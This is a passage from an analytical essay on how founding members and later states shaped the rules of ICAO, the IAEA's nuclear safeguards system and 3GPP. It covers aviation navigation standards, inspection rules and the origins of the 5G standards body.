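The most recent enlargement needed 128 ratifications. ICAO reports that Ecuador supplied the last one on 12 June 2026, along with the last ratification needed for an amendment that enlarged the Air Navigation Commission from 19 members to 21. No large group of states had opposed either change. Ratification usually takes up government time, and often parliamentary time, and few governments treat two more seats on a technical commission as urgent.

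The founders thus made the treaty hard to amend but its technical rules easy to change. If an ICAO standard has stayed in force although influential members wanted it changed, the threshold for amending it is unlikely to be the reason.

### Seats on the Council

The Convention sets three criteria for seats on the Council and names no state. According to Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Assembly has elected this new Council for a three-year term*, the first group consists of states of chief importance in air transport. The second consists of other states that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation, such as radio beacons and control centres. The third consists of states chosen so that every major region of the world has a seat. The Assembly elects all Council members, normally every three years.

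These criteria let the excluded powers in. Italy joined ICAO in 1947, Japan in 1953 and West Germany in 1956. *Complete election of the members of the ICAO Council* (2025), a notice from Cameroon's aviation authority (CCAA), lists the ten states that won seats in the top group in September 2025: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States. Germany, Italy and Japan had not been invited to Chicago. The UN Charter, by contrast, names the Security Council's permanent members, so Germany and Japan still have no permanent seats.

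Earlier members have lost seats too. The Soviet Union and then Russia sat on the Council for decades, but after invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia did not win enough votes to stay. Only 12 of the 21 states on the first Council are among the 40 members listed after the latest vote in *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026). The four states in that title won seats that the 2026 enlargement had created. Ethiopia and Türkiye received 133 votes each, Oman 125 and Indonesia 110 (allAfrica, *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*, 2026).

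The seven members of today's top group that were at Chicago also sat on the first Council, so early membership is associated with long membership. But those states still have some of the world's largest aviation industries, and a rule that rewards importance in air transport would favour them even if they had not been founders. The Council's slow growth did more to protect early members. It reached 36 seats in 2002 and stayed at that size for more than twenty years, so newcomers had to win a seat from another state.

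### Feet, knots and English

Most pilots measure height in feet, speed in knots and distance in nautical miles, although most countries use metres for nearly everything else. ICAO never made feet its preferred unit. Its first annex on units, which the Council adopted in 1948, had a largely metric main table and four interim tables for states that could not yet use it. A 1979 revision based the annex on the modern metric system and allowed the foot, the knot and the nautical mile as temporary alternatives. Members were to stop using these alternatives on dates set by the Council, but the Council has never set those dates.

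In practice, the metric countries moved towards feet. ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly for 1959* (1960) gives heights in metres with feet in brackets, but also uses "flight levels", which measure height in hundreds of feet. American airlines then flew more than 60 percent of the world's scheduled passenger traffic, excluding the Soviet Union and China. Russia, which had used metres throughout the Soviet period, changed to feet for cruising heights in 2011. Chinese controllers still assign heights in metres, and pilots use a table to convert them to feet.

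Controllers keep aircraft apart by height, so changing units at different times in neighbouring countries creates a risk at every border. A worldwide change would also require new charts, instruments and control displays, and new habits for pilots and controllers. The switching cost is collective, as Farrell and Klemperer would expect. It is less clear that this is lock-in. Members have voted for metres twice, but a vote for a goal without a date requires nothing of them, and no influential group of states has pressed for a date. Knots and nautical miles are also useful, because a nautical mile is one minute of latitude on a chart.

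The rule on language was provisional too. From the early 1950s ICAO recommended that pilots and controllers with no other common language speak English over the radio until a more suitable form of speech for aviation was developed, but nobody developed one. Controllers may still use the local language with pilots who speak it, and Air France crews often speak French with controllers in Paris. But since 2003 ICAO has had a standard requiring ground stations on international routes to offer English to any crew that asks. The Council also introduced a minimum level of spoken English for international pilots and controllers, after accidents such as a 1996 collision near Delhi that killed 349 people, in which a Kazakh crew's weak English played a part. Many members could not meet the 2008 deadline, and the Assembly gave them until 2011.

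The delegates in Chicago had also signed the Convention in English only. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) records that members adopted equally authentic French and Spanish texts in 1968. They agreed on a Russian text in 1977, which came into force 22 years later. Members could add languages to the treaty one by one because it can exist in several versions at once. A pilot and a controller, however, need a shared language, and every person who learns English to meet that need makes it harder to switch to another. The use of English began with the American and British lead in aviation, but a Brazilian pilot now needs it to talk to a Turkish controller.

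Members changed an early choice quickly when the change required little retraining and no new equipment. During the war, Allied forces had spelled out letters over the radio with an alphabet that began Able, Baker, Charlie, and these words suited English speakers. ICAO had a new list tested on speakers of English, French and Spanish and introduced it in 1951. After pilots complained about some of the words, ICAO corrected the list in 1956, which produced the alphabet that begins Alfa, Bravo, Charlie.

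### VOR against Decca

In October 1946 representatives of 60 countries watched demonstrations of navigation and landing equipment at an American government test station in Indianapolis. The following month a technical meeting in Montreal recommended the American systems as world standards. The FAA credits the demonstrations with part of this success. The American authorities also sent technical missions to Turkey and six Latin American countries to prepare the way for American equipment. The United States was thus negotiating and building at the same time, as in Farrell and Saloner's mixed system.

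The American navigation system has two parts. The first, VOR, is a beacon that sends out two signals. One has the same phase in every direction, and the phase of the other changes with direction, so the phase difference gives the aircraft's bearing from the beacon. If the signals differ by 90 degrees, the aircraft is due east of the beacon. The second part, distance-measuring equipment (DME), times a radio pulse from the aircraft to the ground station and the reply. At 50 kilometres, the round trip takes about a third of a millisecond. The bearing and distance from a single station give the aircraft's position.

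Britain had developed a navigation system called Decca, which Allied ships used during the war. A Decca receiver compared signals from two transmitters about 70 miles apart. The difference in their arrival times placed the aircraft somewhere on a curved line. A second pair of transmitters gave another line, and the aircraft was where the two lines crossed. A moving pen in the cockpit could draw the route on a map. *Another Look at the Great Area-Coverage Controversy of the 1950's* (Blanchard, 2005) describes the dispute as one between two ideas of navigation. A VOR station helps aircraft flying towards or away from it, so routes tend to run from beacon to beacon, while Decca gave a position anywhere within its coverage.

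VOR had a head start in ICAO's rules. It became the standard aid for the area around airports in 1949, and ICAO promised that no change in the standard would force anyone to replace VOR equipment before a set "protection date". Buyers of Decca had no such guarantee. In January 1959 a regional meeting in Rome planned 126 VOR stations for the Middle East and South East Asia, about 70 more than in the previous plan. It closed one week before the meeting that was to choose between VOR and Decca.

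That meeting opened in Montreal on 10 February 1959 with 37 member states. Hansard (1959), the record of the British Parliament, shows that the British government had told its delegates to "advocate strongly" the Decca system as the only available aid that met the needs of crowded airspace. ICAO called the meeting one of the most disputatious in its history, and the media covered it more closely than most Assemblies. One committee described what a navigation aid had to do, and another compared the two systems under 29 headings. The delegates then recommended VOR for routes as well as airports, and American-style distance-measuring equipment where pilots needed greater precision. They set a protection date of 1 January 1975 for both, nine years later than the old date for VOR. Decca's supporters fought hardest over the distance-measuring equipment.

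After members had commented, the recommendations went to the Council, which approved them by 14 votes to 7 on 8 April 1960. The United States, the Netherlands and West Germany spoke strongly in favour, and Britain, Canada, Australia and South Africa spoke against. *Pictorial Presentation* (1961), an article in a British engineering journal, called the vote a black day for Decca and blamed "political expediency rather than technical merit". The 14 votes were exactly the two-thirds needed, so one more opponent would have defeated the proposal. Decca would still have gained nothing, because VOR would have remained the standard around airports, and Britain needed 14 votes of its own to make Decca the standard.

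Being a founder was not enough to win. Britain, Canada, Australia and India had all been at Chicago and on the first Council, and Hansard (1960) lists India among the Commonwealth countries that opposed the American distance-measuring equipment. West Germany, which had joined only four years earlier, was one of the winning side's main supporters. American airlines flew most of the world's traffic and already used VOR, and the distance-measuring equipment came from a system that the American armed forces were installing. Power and the installed base both favoured the American system, so the vote cannot show how much each mattered.

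The argument continued after the vote. Eurocontrol, a new organization for air traffic control in western Europe, asked companies for a navigation system that could be in use by 1965. *Eurocontrol Navigation System Proposal* (1962) describes how Decca and its French and German partners offered a system like Decca's, while another group of British, French and German members offered one called VORDAC. European airlines kept using VOR and DME. In 2005, Blanchard still thought a change was unlikely in the near future, despite satellite navigation. American planners have since decided to close about a third of their VOR stations and keep the rest in case satellite signals fail.

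### Why airlines kept the old landing system

The instrument landing system (ILS) guides pilots to the runway through cloud or fog. An antenna beyond the far end of the runway sends two overlapping beams, each carrying a different tone, and a receiver in the aircraft compares their strength. A stronger 90-hertz tone means the aircraft is too far left, a stronger 150-hertz tone means it is too far right, and equal tones mean it is in line with the runway. A second antenna beside the runway does the same for height, normally along a slope of three degrees, which puts an aircraft about 520 metres up when it is 10 kilometres from touchdown.

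The founders had an alternative in 1946, in which a radar operator on the ground talked the pilot down. ILS let pilots read their own position from a dial, and later let an autopilot follow the beams. But it offers only one straight path, and buildings, hills and other aircraft can bend its beams. It has only 40 channels, and its direction beam uses frequencies just above FM radio, so strong FM stations can interfere with it.

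By the early 1970s ICAO was looking for a microwave landing system, or MLS, to replace the instrument landing system. CSIRO's *Interscan aircraft landing system*, from Australia's national research agency, describes how the physicist Paul Wild answered ICAO's invitation with a small team in 1971. Three large American teams and groups from Britain, France and Germany also took part. The Australians developed their idea with the United States. A narrow beam sweeps across the sky and back, and the aircraft measures the time between the two passes. At a sweep of 20,000 degrees a second, a difference of 100 microseconds corresponds to one degree. The system let pilots follow curved paths and come in at different angles, and it depended less on flat ground around the antenna.

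The main rival was a British system that worked out the angle from the Doppler effect, the shift in frequency caused by movement. Pogust (1978), in *Avionics*, described the two as contending for the international standard. According to lecture slides from UTM, a Malaysian university (*AIA19 Avionics MLS*, 2017), an ICAO panel recommended the scanning beam in March 1977, and a larger meeting endorsed it in April 1978. The American programme had spent considerable time and money on ICAO that its planners had not foreseen in 1971. The 1978 meeting also proposed to protect ILS until 1 January 1995, and ICAO later planned for MLS to replace it as the standard in 1998.

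The strongest founder had beaten Britain again, and this time the Council had formally accepted a successor. Airlines were unconvinced from the start. *MLS — A further development* (1978), a statement by British Airways, reports that the technical committee of IATA, the airlines' association, saw no early need for the new system. Most of its members expected it to be ten years before airlines used it much. They wanted ICAO to decide quickly only because small airports were already buying microwave systems that did not match one another. British Airways had a reason to play down the urgency while a British system was losing, but it was reporting the committee's unanimous view.

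Airlines had understandable doubts about MLS. Its receivers worked only at airports with MLS transmitters, and the transmitters helped only the few aircraft with receivers. Airlines and airports both had to keep ILS as well, and while ICAO protected it, neither lost anything by waiting. The extra benefits of MLS mattered mainly at airports with mountains, crowded airspace or bad radio interference. FlightGlobal reported in the 1990s that airlines and airports were content with ILS in many places, where the only fault was the age of some installations. Their main worry was that if they replaced an old ILS with a new one, ICAO would change the standard and make it obsolete.

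Satellite navigation gave the United States a reason to drop its own system, MLS. In April 1993 the head of the FAA told a congressional committee that the agency would not commit to producing MLS until it knew whether GPS, the American satellite system, could guide aircraft in the worst visibility, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1993). The FAA stopped developing MLS the next year. Radio interference also became less pressing, because new ILS receivers had better filters against FM broadcasts. ICAO required these receivers from 1998, and improving ILS was cheaper than replacing it.

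In 1995 ICAO gave up its plan for a worldwide change from ILS to MLS. The journalist Kieran Daly reported that a special meeting in Montreal had kept ILS as an international standard "for the foreseeable future" and encouraged MLS only where an airport needed it and the benefits justified the cost. IATA also secured a non-binding recommendation that airports give five years' warning before they shut down any landing system.

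Some Europeans did go ahead with MLS. Evans (2003), in *MLS*, noted that many American experts already considered it history, but that British Airways was investing in it, as were Heathrow's operator and Britain's air traffic service. Heathrow used MLS for landings in fog for some years and withdrew it in 2017. Engineers Australia's *Microwave Landing System* (2013), which celebrates the Australian invention, acknowledges that most of the world's commercial airports still use ILS.

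From 1978 to 1993, this was a case of lock-in. The United States, the leading founder, wanted a change, and the Council had adopted an agreed alternative, so the obstacle was the installed base rather than the amendment threshold or a lack of votes. In the dispute over accounting rates, the United States could act alone because American companies made the payments. It had no comparable power over landing systems, since no government could order foreign airports to buy transmitters.

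After 1993 the explanation changes, because the United States no longer wanted MLS. A defender of Krasner's view could argue that MLS failed when the strongest state abandoned it, and that nobody knows what ten more years of American pressure would have achieved. But the installed base had also shaped what the United States wanted, because ILS was working at hundreds of American airports and the FAA could therefore wait for satellites.

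Unlike MLS, satellite systems have since spread widely. Thousands of American runways, many at small airports that never had ILS, now have approaches that depend on satellite signals and need no transmitter at the runway. Designers made these approaches look like ILS to the pilot, with the same needles for direction and height. Large airports mostly added them and kept their ILS transmitters.

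## The IAEA: who wrote the rules of nuclear safeguards

ICAO's founders also wrote its first technical rules, so it is hard to separate the influence of founding a body from the influence of writing a particular standard. The two are easier to separate at the IAEA, because its founders agreed on only an outline of nuclear safeguards in 1956, and groups that only partly overlapped with them wrote the detailed rules in 1961, 1965 and 1970–71. Safeguards are checks that nuclear material declared as civilian stays in civilian use. Inspectors measure the material and compare it with what the state has reported. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually mean similar checks.

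### Eight states, then twelve

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and plutonium to an international agency for peaceful use. Fischer, who helped to negotiate the Agency's Statute and then worked there for more than twenty years, describes what followed in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that the plan would spread bomb-grade material around the world. His American counterpart, John Foster Dulles, doubted this until an aide explained that Molotov was better informed than he was. When the Soviets asked how the Americans would stop the spread, the best answer they got was that "ways could be found".

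The United States decided to go ahead without the Soviet Union. In early 1955 it began drafting a statute in Washington with Britain, France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and later Portugal. The last five were included because of their uranium. The eight planned to agree on a text, set up the agency and only then invite other states to join.

The Soviet Union changed its mind in July 1955 and joined the drafting group in February 1956, along with Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India. The group, now twelve states, finished its text in eight weeks without altering the structure of the earlier draft. That autumn 82 states met in New York to approve the text. The twelve had also drafted the rules of the conference, which required a two-thirds majority for any amendment and allowed little time to propose one. The final Statute was essentially their draft, as Büthe and Mattli would expect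 when most participants join only at the last stage.

India resisted safeguards most firmly. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led its nuclear programme, warned that "23 gentlemen in Vienna", meaning the Agency's future Board, would dominate the countries that accepted its help. India also argued that countries with their own uranium would escape control. France opposed safeguards on natural uranium, and the Soviet Union generally tried to limit the Agency's responsibilities. The United States, Britain and Canada blocked most of these attempts, although India won a phrase that limited the Agency's rights to those relevant to each project. Where safeguards applied, the Statute gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", but they applied only where a state received the Agency's help or asked for them. Membership alone required a state only to pay its share of the costs.

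One late addition to the Statute became unexpectedly important. Thailand, evidently at American prompting, proposed that a state could ask the Agency to apply safeguards to any of its own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought the idea naive because they believed no sensible government would volunteer for inspection. A drafting committee did not bother to write a rule on who would pay. Twelve years later, states negotiated the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). It requires members without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept inspection, and Thailand's clause gave the Agency a legal basis for inspecting those members.

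The pool of nuclear material, by contrast, was never created. Many members of the US Congress preferred to supply friendly countries directly, and the Agency arranged only a few sales of reactors and fuel. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, quoted by the Toynbee Prize Foundation (2024), writes that the founders neither foresaw nor ruled out a worldwide role for the Agency in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

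### A Board for the most advanced

The founders gave the Board of Governors unusual power. It approves safeguards agreements, appoints inspectors and judges whether a state has broken its agreement. If a state has, the Board reports it to the UN Security Council. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, can send the Board's budget back but cannot change it. The twelve therefore had good reason to want seats on the Board.

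An Indian formula settled who would get seats on the Board. The five states with the most advanced nuclear technology, a measure that also counted the production of uranium and other raw materials, would have seats for as long as they kept that position. Everyone understood these to be the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. In each region without one of the five, the leading state would have a seat for as long as it led the region, which meant Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia. Belgium would alternate with Portugal, and Czechoslovakia with Poland, and one seat was for a supplier of technical assistance. The General Conference would elect the other ten members. Nine of the twelve drafters gave themselves seats that were permanent in practice, and the other three would serve every other year. The Statute still commits the IAEA to "the sovereign equality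 of all its members" (IAEA, 2026), but this did not apply to seats on the Board.

The formula named no states, so the top group could change, as it could at ICAO. An amendment approved in 1970 and in force from 1973 enlarged the group from five to nine, which made room for West Germany and Italy. China joined in the 1980s. But forty years after the Statute, Fischer found that every state with a continuous seat in 1956 had kept it except South Africa, which was without its seat from 1977 to 1995.

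Most of those states also have large nuclear industries, so power could explain their seats, but it does not explain Australia's. When Fischer wrote, Australia had no nuclear power station and only one research reactor. It kept its seat because the uranium producers of 1955–56 had made sure that the formula counted uranium mining. Under a different definition, Indonesia, which had three research reactors, might have challenged for the seat.

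The most recent attempt to change the Board has stalled. In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment to enlarge it from 35 seats to 43, which needs acceptance by two-thirds of all members. In June 2025 the IAEA (2025) counted 68 of the 120 acceptances needed. Niger and Senegal have accepted since then, so the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* now lists 70. Of these, 41 came by the end of 2004 and 29 in the two decades since. At that slower pace, the remaining 50 acceptances would take until the 2060s, and the number needed rises as the Agency admits new members.

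The United States, Russia, China, India and Australia are not on the list. Each sits on the Board every year and would gain little from a larger one, but that cannot be the only reason, because France, Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan are in the same position and accepted long ago. The amendment also takes effect only once members agree on which region each belongs to, and states in the Middle East have not wanted Israel in theirs. ICAO's latest enlargement took ten years, and the IAEA has already spent 27 on this one. The amendment threshold is the direct obstacle, although progress has been slow more because of indifference than open opposition.

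### The rulebooks of 1961 and 1965

The Statute defined what inspectors were allowed to do but not how they should do it. In 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed delaying the creation of a safeguards division, but the Board rejected this by 17 votes to 6. The Agency hired its first inspector two years after its founding and carried out its first inspection in 1962, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors for Peace*, a review of Roehrlich's history.

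While the Agency argued, a rival already had a working inspection system. This was Euratom, a nuclear community created by six western European countries. In 1958 the United States was about to sign an agreement letting Euratom's inspectors check American material in its members' plants. The Agency's first director general, the former American congressman Sterling Cole, sent telegrams of protest to Washington, and the American representative on the Board warned that the Agency might as well be "finished". The United States went ahead because the Agency had no working system of its own and because President Eisenhower wanted to strengthen western Europe. The agreement kept the Agency's inspectors out of most of the region until the late 1970s.

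The first rulebook was INFCIRC/26 (short for "information circular"), which the Board approved in January 1961. The Agency's staff had drafted it, and a committee of experts under Gunnar Randers, the head of Norway's atomic energy institute, had reworked it. It covered only reactors that produced up to 100 megawatts of heat, which were mostly for research. A companion document from the same year required at least a week's notice of each inspection and let the state refuse any named inspector and choose the route inspectors took. Fischer writes that many governments were shocked at the idea of foreigners inspecting their most advanced industry.

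The IAEA had planned a general review of these rules after two years, and by then the politics had changed. In June 1963 the Soviet governor told a startled Board that his country had always regarded safeguards as the Agency's most important task. Relations with the United States had improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union regretted helping China towards a bomb. Fischer thinks the Soviet Union changed its position mainly because it wanted international inspectors to watch West Germany's growing nuclear industry.

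With both superpowers in favour, a second committee under Randers wrote INFCIRC/66 within a year. The General Conference endorsed it unanimously in 1965. The Board extended it in 1966 to plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, and in 1968 to fuel factories. As Krasner would expect, a shift in the interests of one of the strongest states ended years of deadlock, and neither the Statute nor the first rulebook slowed the change.

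INFCIRC/66 still applied safeguards plant by plant, an approach the IAEA later called "facility oriented". A state accepted checks on particular reactors or shipments and promised not to use them for any military purpose, but its other plants could remain outside safeguards. INFCIRC/66 is still in use for India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, so the Agency works under two sets of rules, much as the ITU has two versions of one treaty.

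### How inspectors count plutonium

The NPT came into force in March 1970 and required members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The Agency needed a method for checking a whole country.

The method resembles warehouse accounting. A state first declares all its nuclear material and then reports every change. Its plants consist of material balance areas, in which staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or remains. If an area starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships out 480, its books should show 220 kilograms at the end. If staff clean out the equipment and measure 218, the missing 2 kilograms are called "material unaccounted for". The inspectors check the books, take their own measurements and judge whether ordinary measurement error could explain the gap.

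The gap matters when it approaches a significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state could make one bomb. The Agency sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235). The IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* gives the aim of safeguards as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". A secondary aim is to deter states from diverting material by making them fear early discovery.

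Measurement error limits what this method can achieve at large plants. In 1967 ten inspectors tested it at a plant in New York State that was separating plutonium from ten tons of used fuel, and less than 0.3 percent of the material went unaccounted for, which was a good result. But at a plant that handles 10,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, 0.3 percent is 30 kilograms, almost four significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has opened a store or moved a container.

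Inspectors track nuclear material at strategic points, which the IAEA defines as places that together provide the information "necessary and sufficient" for safeguards. Examples are the tank where dissolved fuel enters a plant and the store where plutonium leaves it. The idea is that an inspector who knows exactly what goes in and out does not need to see the machinery in between.

### What West Germany and Japan asked for

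Strategic points suited companies that wanted to protect their machinery, and a West German research centre in Karlsruhe did most to develop the idea. Professors Wolf Häfele and Karl Wirtz argued for checking the flow of material with instruments instead of sending in more inspectors. Their approach entered the preamble of the NPT in 1968, in non-binding language, so West Germany already had an agreed text to cite when negotiations on the detailed rules began.

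In March 1970 the director general sent members a draft agreement that his staff had based on INFCIRC/66. The 31 replies showed that the draft was inadequate. Meanwhile, after some controversy, the Board had set up a committee open to every member. According to *The History of the Starting Point* (Vestergaard 2016), about 50 states took part and the committee held 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971. By comparison, twelve states had drafted the Statute.

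West Germany and Japan were not among those twelve, but the United States and the Soviet Union now wanted them to ratify the NPT, which both had signed. A treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would mean much less without the two most capable industrial states that had no such weapons. Ungerer (1971), West Germany's representative in Vienna, explains their concerns in *Safeguards*. States with large nuclear industries feared that inspections would hold back their economic and technical development while states with nuclear weapons escaped inspection. They also worried about industrial secrets. Countries outside Euratom, Japan above all, wanted the same treatment as those inside it.

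Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, writing in the same collection, made the case on technical grounds. He argued that safeguards should deter diversion and need not catch it as it happens, so the Agency could rely largely on national accounts and statistics. He thought an inspector's occasional observations might not even be the most reliable evidence. The counter-argument was that a state determined to cheat would also falsify its accounts.

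The United States, the Soviet Union and Canada pressed for wide access and independent checks. The resulting document, INFCIRC/153, was a compromise. Routine inspections take place only at strategic points agreed with the state. The Agency should ask for no more information than it needs, it must use the state's own accounting system, and its inspectors may spend only a limited time at each plant.

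Japan had also proposed that the Agency should check only whether a national system was working, not whether its findings were correct. The proposal failed, and the Agency kept the right to make its own measurements and to ask for a special inspection, which can go beyond the strategic points if the Agency finds a state's information inadequate. For the most sensitive plants, the notice of a routine inspection fell from a week to 24 hours, and some inspections could come without warning. The 1971 text covered far more material than the 1961 text and allowed more independent checking, but it confined routine inspectors to fewer places inside a plant.

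West Germany and the four other Euratom members without nuclear weapons then also asked that Euratom apply the safeguards while the Agency made spot checks. The Agency refused, and in 1973 they agreed that both would inspect, with Euratom's inspectors spending more days at each plant than the Agency's. Japan obtained a similar arrangement on condition that it built an equally independent national system. The Agency justified these special terms on technical grounds. Fischer calls this "a convenient fiction", because West Germany and Japan would not have ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty without them. The five Euratom members ratified in May 1975 and Japan in June 1976.

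### The ceiling on inspection days

The limit on inspections at plutonium plants shows how precisely the committee bargained. The IAEA's model agreement allows at most 30 × √E person-days of routine inspection a year at each plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent. A person-day is up to eight hours of access for one inspector. E is the plant's stock of nuclear material or its yearly throughput, whichever is larger, in effective kilograms. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 percent or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kilograms at 90 percent count as 81 effective kilograms, and a tonne at 4 percent counts as only 1.6.

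The committee added a rule that the ceiling can never be lower than 1.5 person-years, or 450 days at 300 days per person-year. The formula gives a higher ceiling only above 225 effective kilograms, where √E exceeds 15.

| E (effective kilograms) | 30 × √E | Ceiling in person-days | Days per effective kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 450 (floor) | 4.5 |
| 225 | 450 | 450 | 2.0 |
| 400 | 600 | 600 | 1.5 |
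| 2,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.3 |

Above the floor, a plant's ceiling on inspection days doubles only when its plutonium quadruples. This is sensible in that a few inspectors on each shift can watch the same strategic points however much material flows past. But it gives the largest plants the least inspection time per kilogram, and because measurement error grows in proportion to the flow, those plants could also have the most material go missing unnoticed. A power reactor, whose fuel is in rods that can be counted, has a ceiling of only 50 days. A plant with five effective kilograms or less, which is below one significant quantity of plutonium, can receive at most one routine inspection a year.

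Imai did not think the committee had got this right, and he wondered whether the paragraphs on the frequency of inspection would have been different if the negotiators had had more time. The model agreement lets the Agency and a state change the figures if the Board finds the change reasonable. But the state has to agree, so a hurried compromise like the ceiling can last.

### Iraq in 1991

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted safeguards under INFCIRC/153. In the 1980s inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the declared reactor fuel, and Iraq's accounts balanced. After the Gulf War of 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose its weapons programmes, and IAEA teams gained far more access than the normal rules allowed. They found a large secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings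 that inspectors had no routine reason to enter, and some at sites Iraq had never declared.

After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also made a crash plan to use the highly enriched fuel that was under safeguards, but the war interrupted it. Regular inspections and ordinary accounting might have revealed this diversion, though only after it had begun. They could not have revealed the enrichment programme, because nobody had entered its uranium in the accounts. That failure came from the limit on where inspectors could go. The ceiling on inspection days had little to do with it, since more days would not have helped.

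Even that limit came partly from habit. Under the standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, the Agency has the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards cover all of a state's peaceful nuclear material, whether or not the state declares it. The agreement also allowed special inspections, but for twenty years the Agency did not use them to look for undeclared sites. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the Agency could do so. The first serious attempt came a year later in North Korea, which refused the inspectors and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council.

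### A second agreement on top of the first

Members responded by layering new rules on top of the old ones. In May 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which a state can sign alongside its existing agreement. INFCIRC/153 remains in force. A state with a protocol must also report on uranium mines, nuclear research that does not involve nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit such places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect microscopic particles that reveal past enrichment.

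The protocol is voluntary because the Board could not add new duties to agreements states had already concluded. By the mid-2020s it was in force in about 140 states, including all five that the NPT recognizes as nuclear powers. Argentina, Brazil and Egypt, which all have nuclear programmes, have declined to join. Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's plants through a joint agency. Egypt objects to accepting more controls while Israel remains outside the NPT.

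Iran shows what this choice means in practice. It applied the protocol voluntarily between 2003 and 2006 and again from 2016, but stopped in 2021. In June 2025 the Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several places amounted to non-compliance (IAEA, 2026, draft Board text). After Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites that month, Iran also stopped providing some of the declarations that its basic agreement requires. According to an IAEA report (2026), the Agency warned Iran in a letter of 29 January that, without declarations and access, it could not conclude that all declared material was accounted for. The 1971 system starts from what a state declares, so inspectors have nothing to verify when a state stops declaring.

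### Founders or authors?

Being a founder was neither necessary nor sufficient for shaping the safeguards rules. India was one of the twelve founders and sat on the Board from the start, but it lost nearly every early vote on safeguards. West Germany and Japan took no part in drafting the Statute, yet they did more than most of the twelve to shape INFCIRC/153. The founders had written a broad right of access into the Statute. INFCIRC/153 narrowed that right in 1971, so routine inspectors have less freedom today than the founding text would have given them.

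INFCIRC/153 also comes close to lock-in on the three questions. The negotiators had alternatives, including the staff's draft based on INFCIRC/66 and the wider access that the United States and the Soviet Union preferred. Influential members tried to strengthen the rules after 1991, but they could not change the basic terms because the Agency had put them into effect through a separate agreement with each state. There are about 180 of these agreements, and each lasts as long as the state belongs to the NPT and can be amended only with that state's consent. A state that ignores a new protocol therefore keeps the terms of 1971, whereas an ICAO member that ignores a new standard is bound by it.

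The first two rulebooks were easier to replace because they applied to few reactors and the IAEA had promised to review INFCIRC/66 periodically. The Agency wrote three rulebooks in ten years and then none for 25 years. The pause began once it had copied one text into dozens of contracts, which made the rules hard to change, as installed equipment does for a technical standard.

The power of West Germany and Japan explains how the terms of 1971 came about better than it explains why they lasted. Both countries had leverage until they ratified, and much less after 1976. The limits they had won stayed in place even after both had lost much of their attachment to them, since Japan brought an Additional Protocol into force in 1999 and Germany did so with its European partners in 2004. Today the narrower terms most benefit states such as Egypt and Brazil, which had little to do with writing them.

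The founders still mattered, but less directly. Their Board approved every rulebook, and its decision to open the 1970 committee to all members let West Germany and Japan negotiate as equals. They also created an Agency that could inspect only with consent, and that condition bound all later rules. Perhaps no other arrangement was possible. Ungerer argued in 1971 that failed negotiations would have hindered NPT ratification in a number of countries or made it impossible. If he was right, wider access for inspectors would have meant fewer countries to inspect, and the 1971 limits were necessary to bring West Germany and Japan under safeguards at all.

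## 3GPP and the fights over 5G

3GPP can change its standards without the state-by-state consent needed to change the IAEA's 1971 rules. Its members write a new generation of mobile standards roughly every ten years, so a company that came too late to shape one generation can try to shape the next. Any lasting advantage for 3GPP's founders must therefore come from its procedures, its patent rules or the networks already in use.

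### Copenhagen, 1998

By the late 1990s, operators in more than a hundred countries used GSM, the digital mobile system that Europeans had developed together. Its main rival, cdmaOne, came from the Californian company Qualcomm and was strong in the United States and South Korea. Both needed a third-generation (3G) successor that could carry data as well as calls.

A mobile network has two parts. The radio network connects phones to masts. The core network, made up of the switches and databases behind the masts, keeps track of each phone, connects its calls and lets it work abroad. Operators that had paid for a GSM core wanted to keep it and add a new radio network.

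Five standards bodies agreed to form 3GPP in Copenhagen on 4 December 1998: ARIB and TTC from Japan, ETSI from Europe, T1 from the United States and TTA from South Korea. The six-page *Third Generation Partnership Project Agreement* (1998) commits them to a system based on "evolved GSM core networks" and states that 3GPP is not a legal entity. The partners turn 3GPP's specifications into standards under their own names. According to the minutes of an early 3GPP meeting, ETSI would bring its 3G work into the project and keep the second generation for itself.

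The Europeans had already compromised on the radio network. In January 1998 ETSI's members were divided between two designs, and neither had the 71 percent of the vote that ETSI's rules required, so they adopted both. W-CDMA, which Ericsson and Nokia favoured, used pairs of frequency bands, one for each direction of traffic. TD-CDMA, which Siemens favoured, used single bands in which the two directions took turns.

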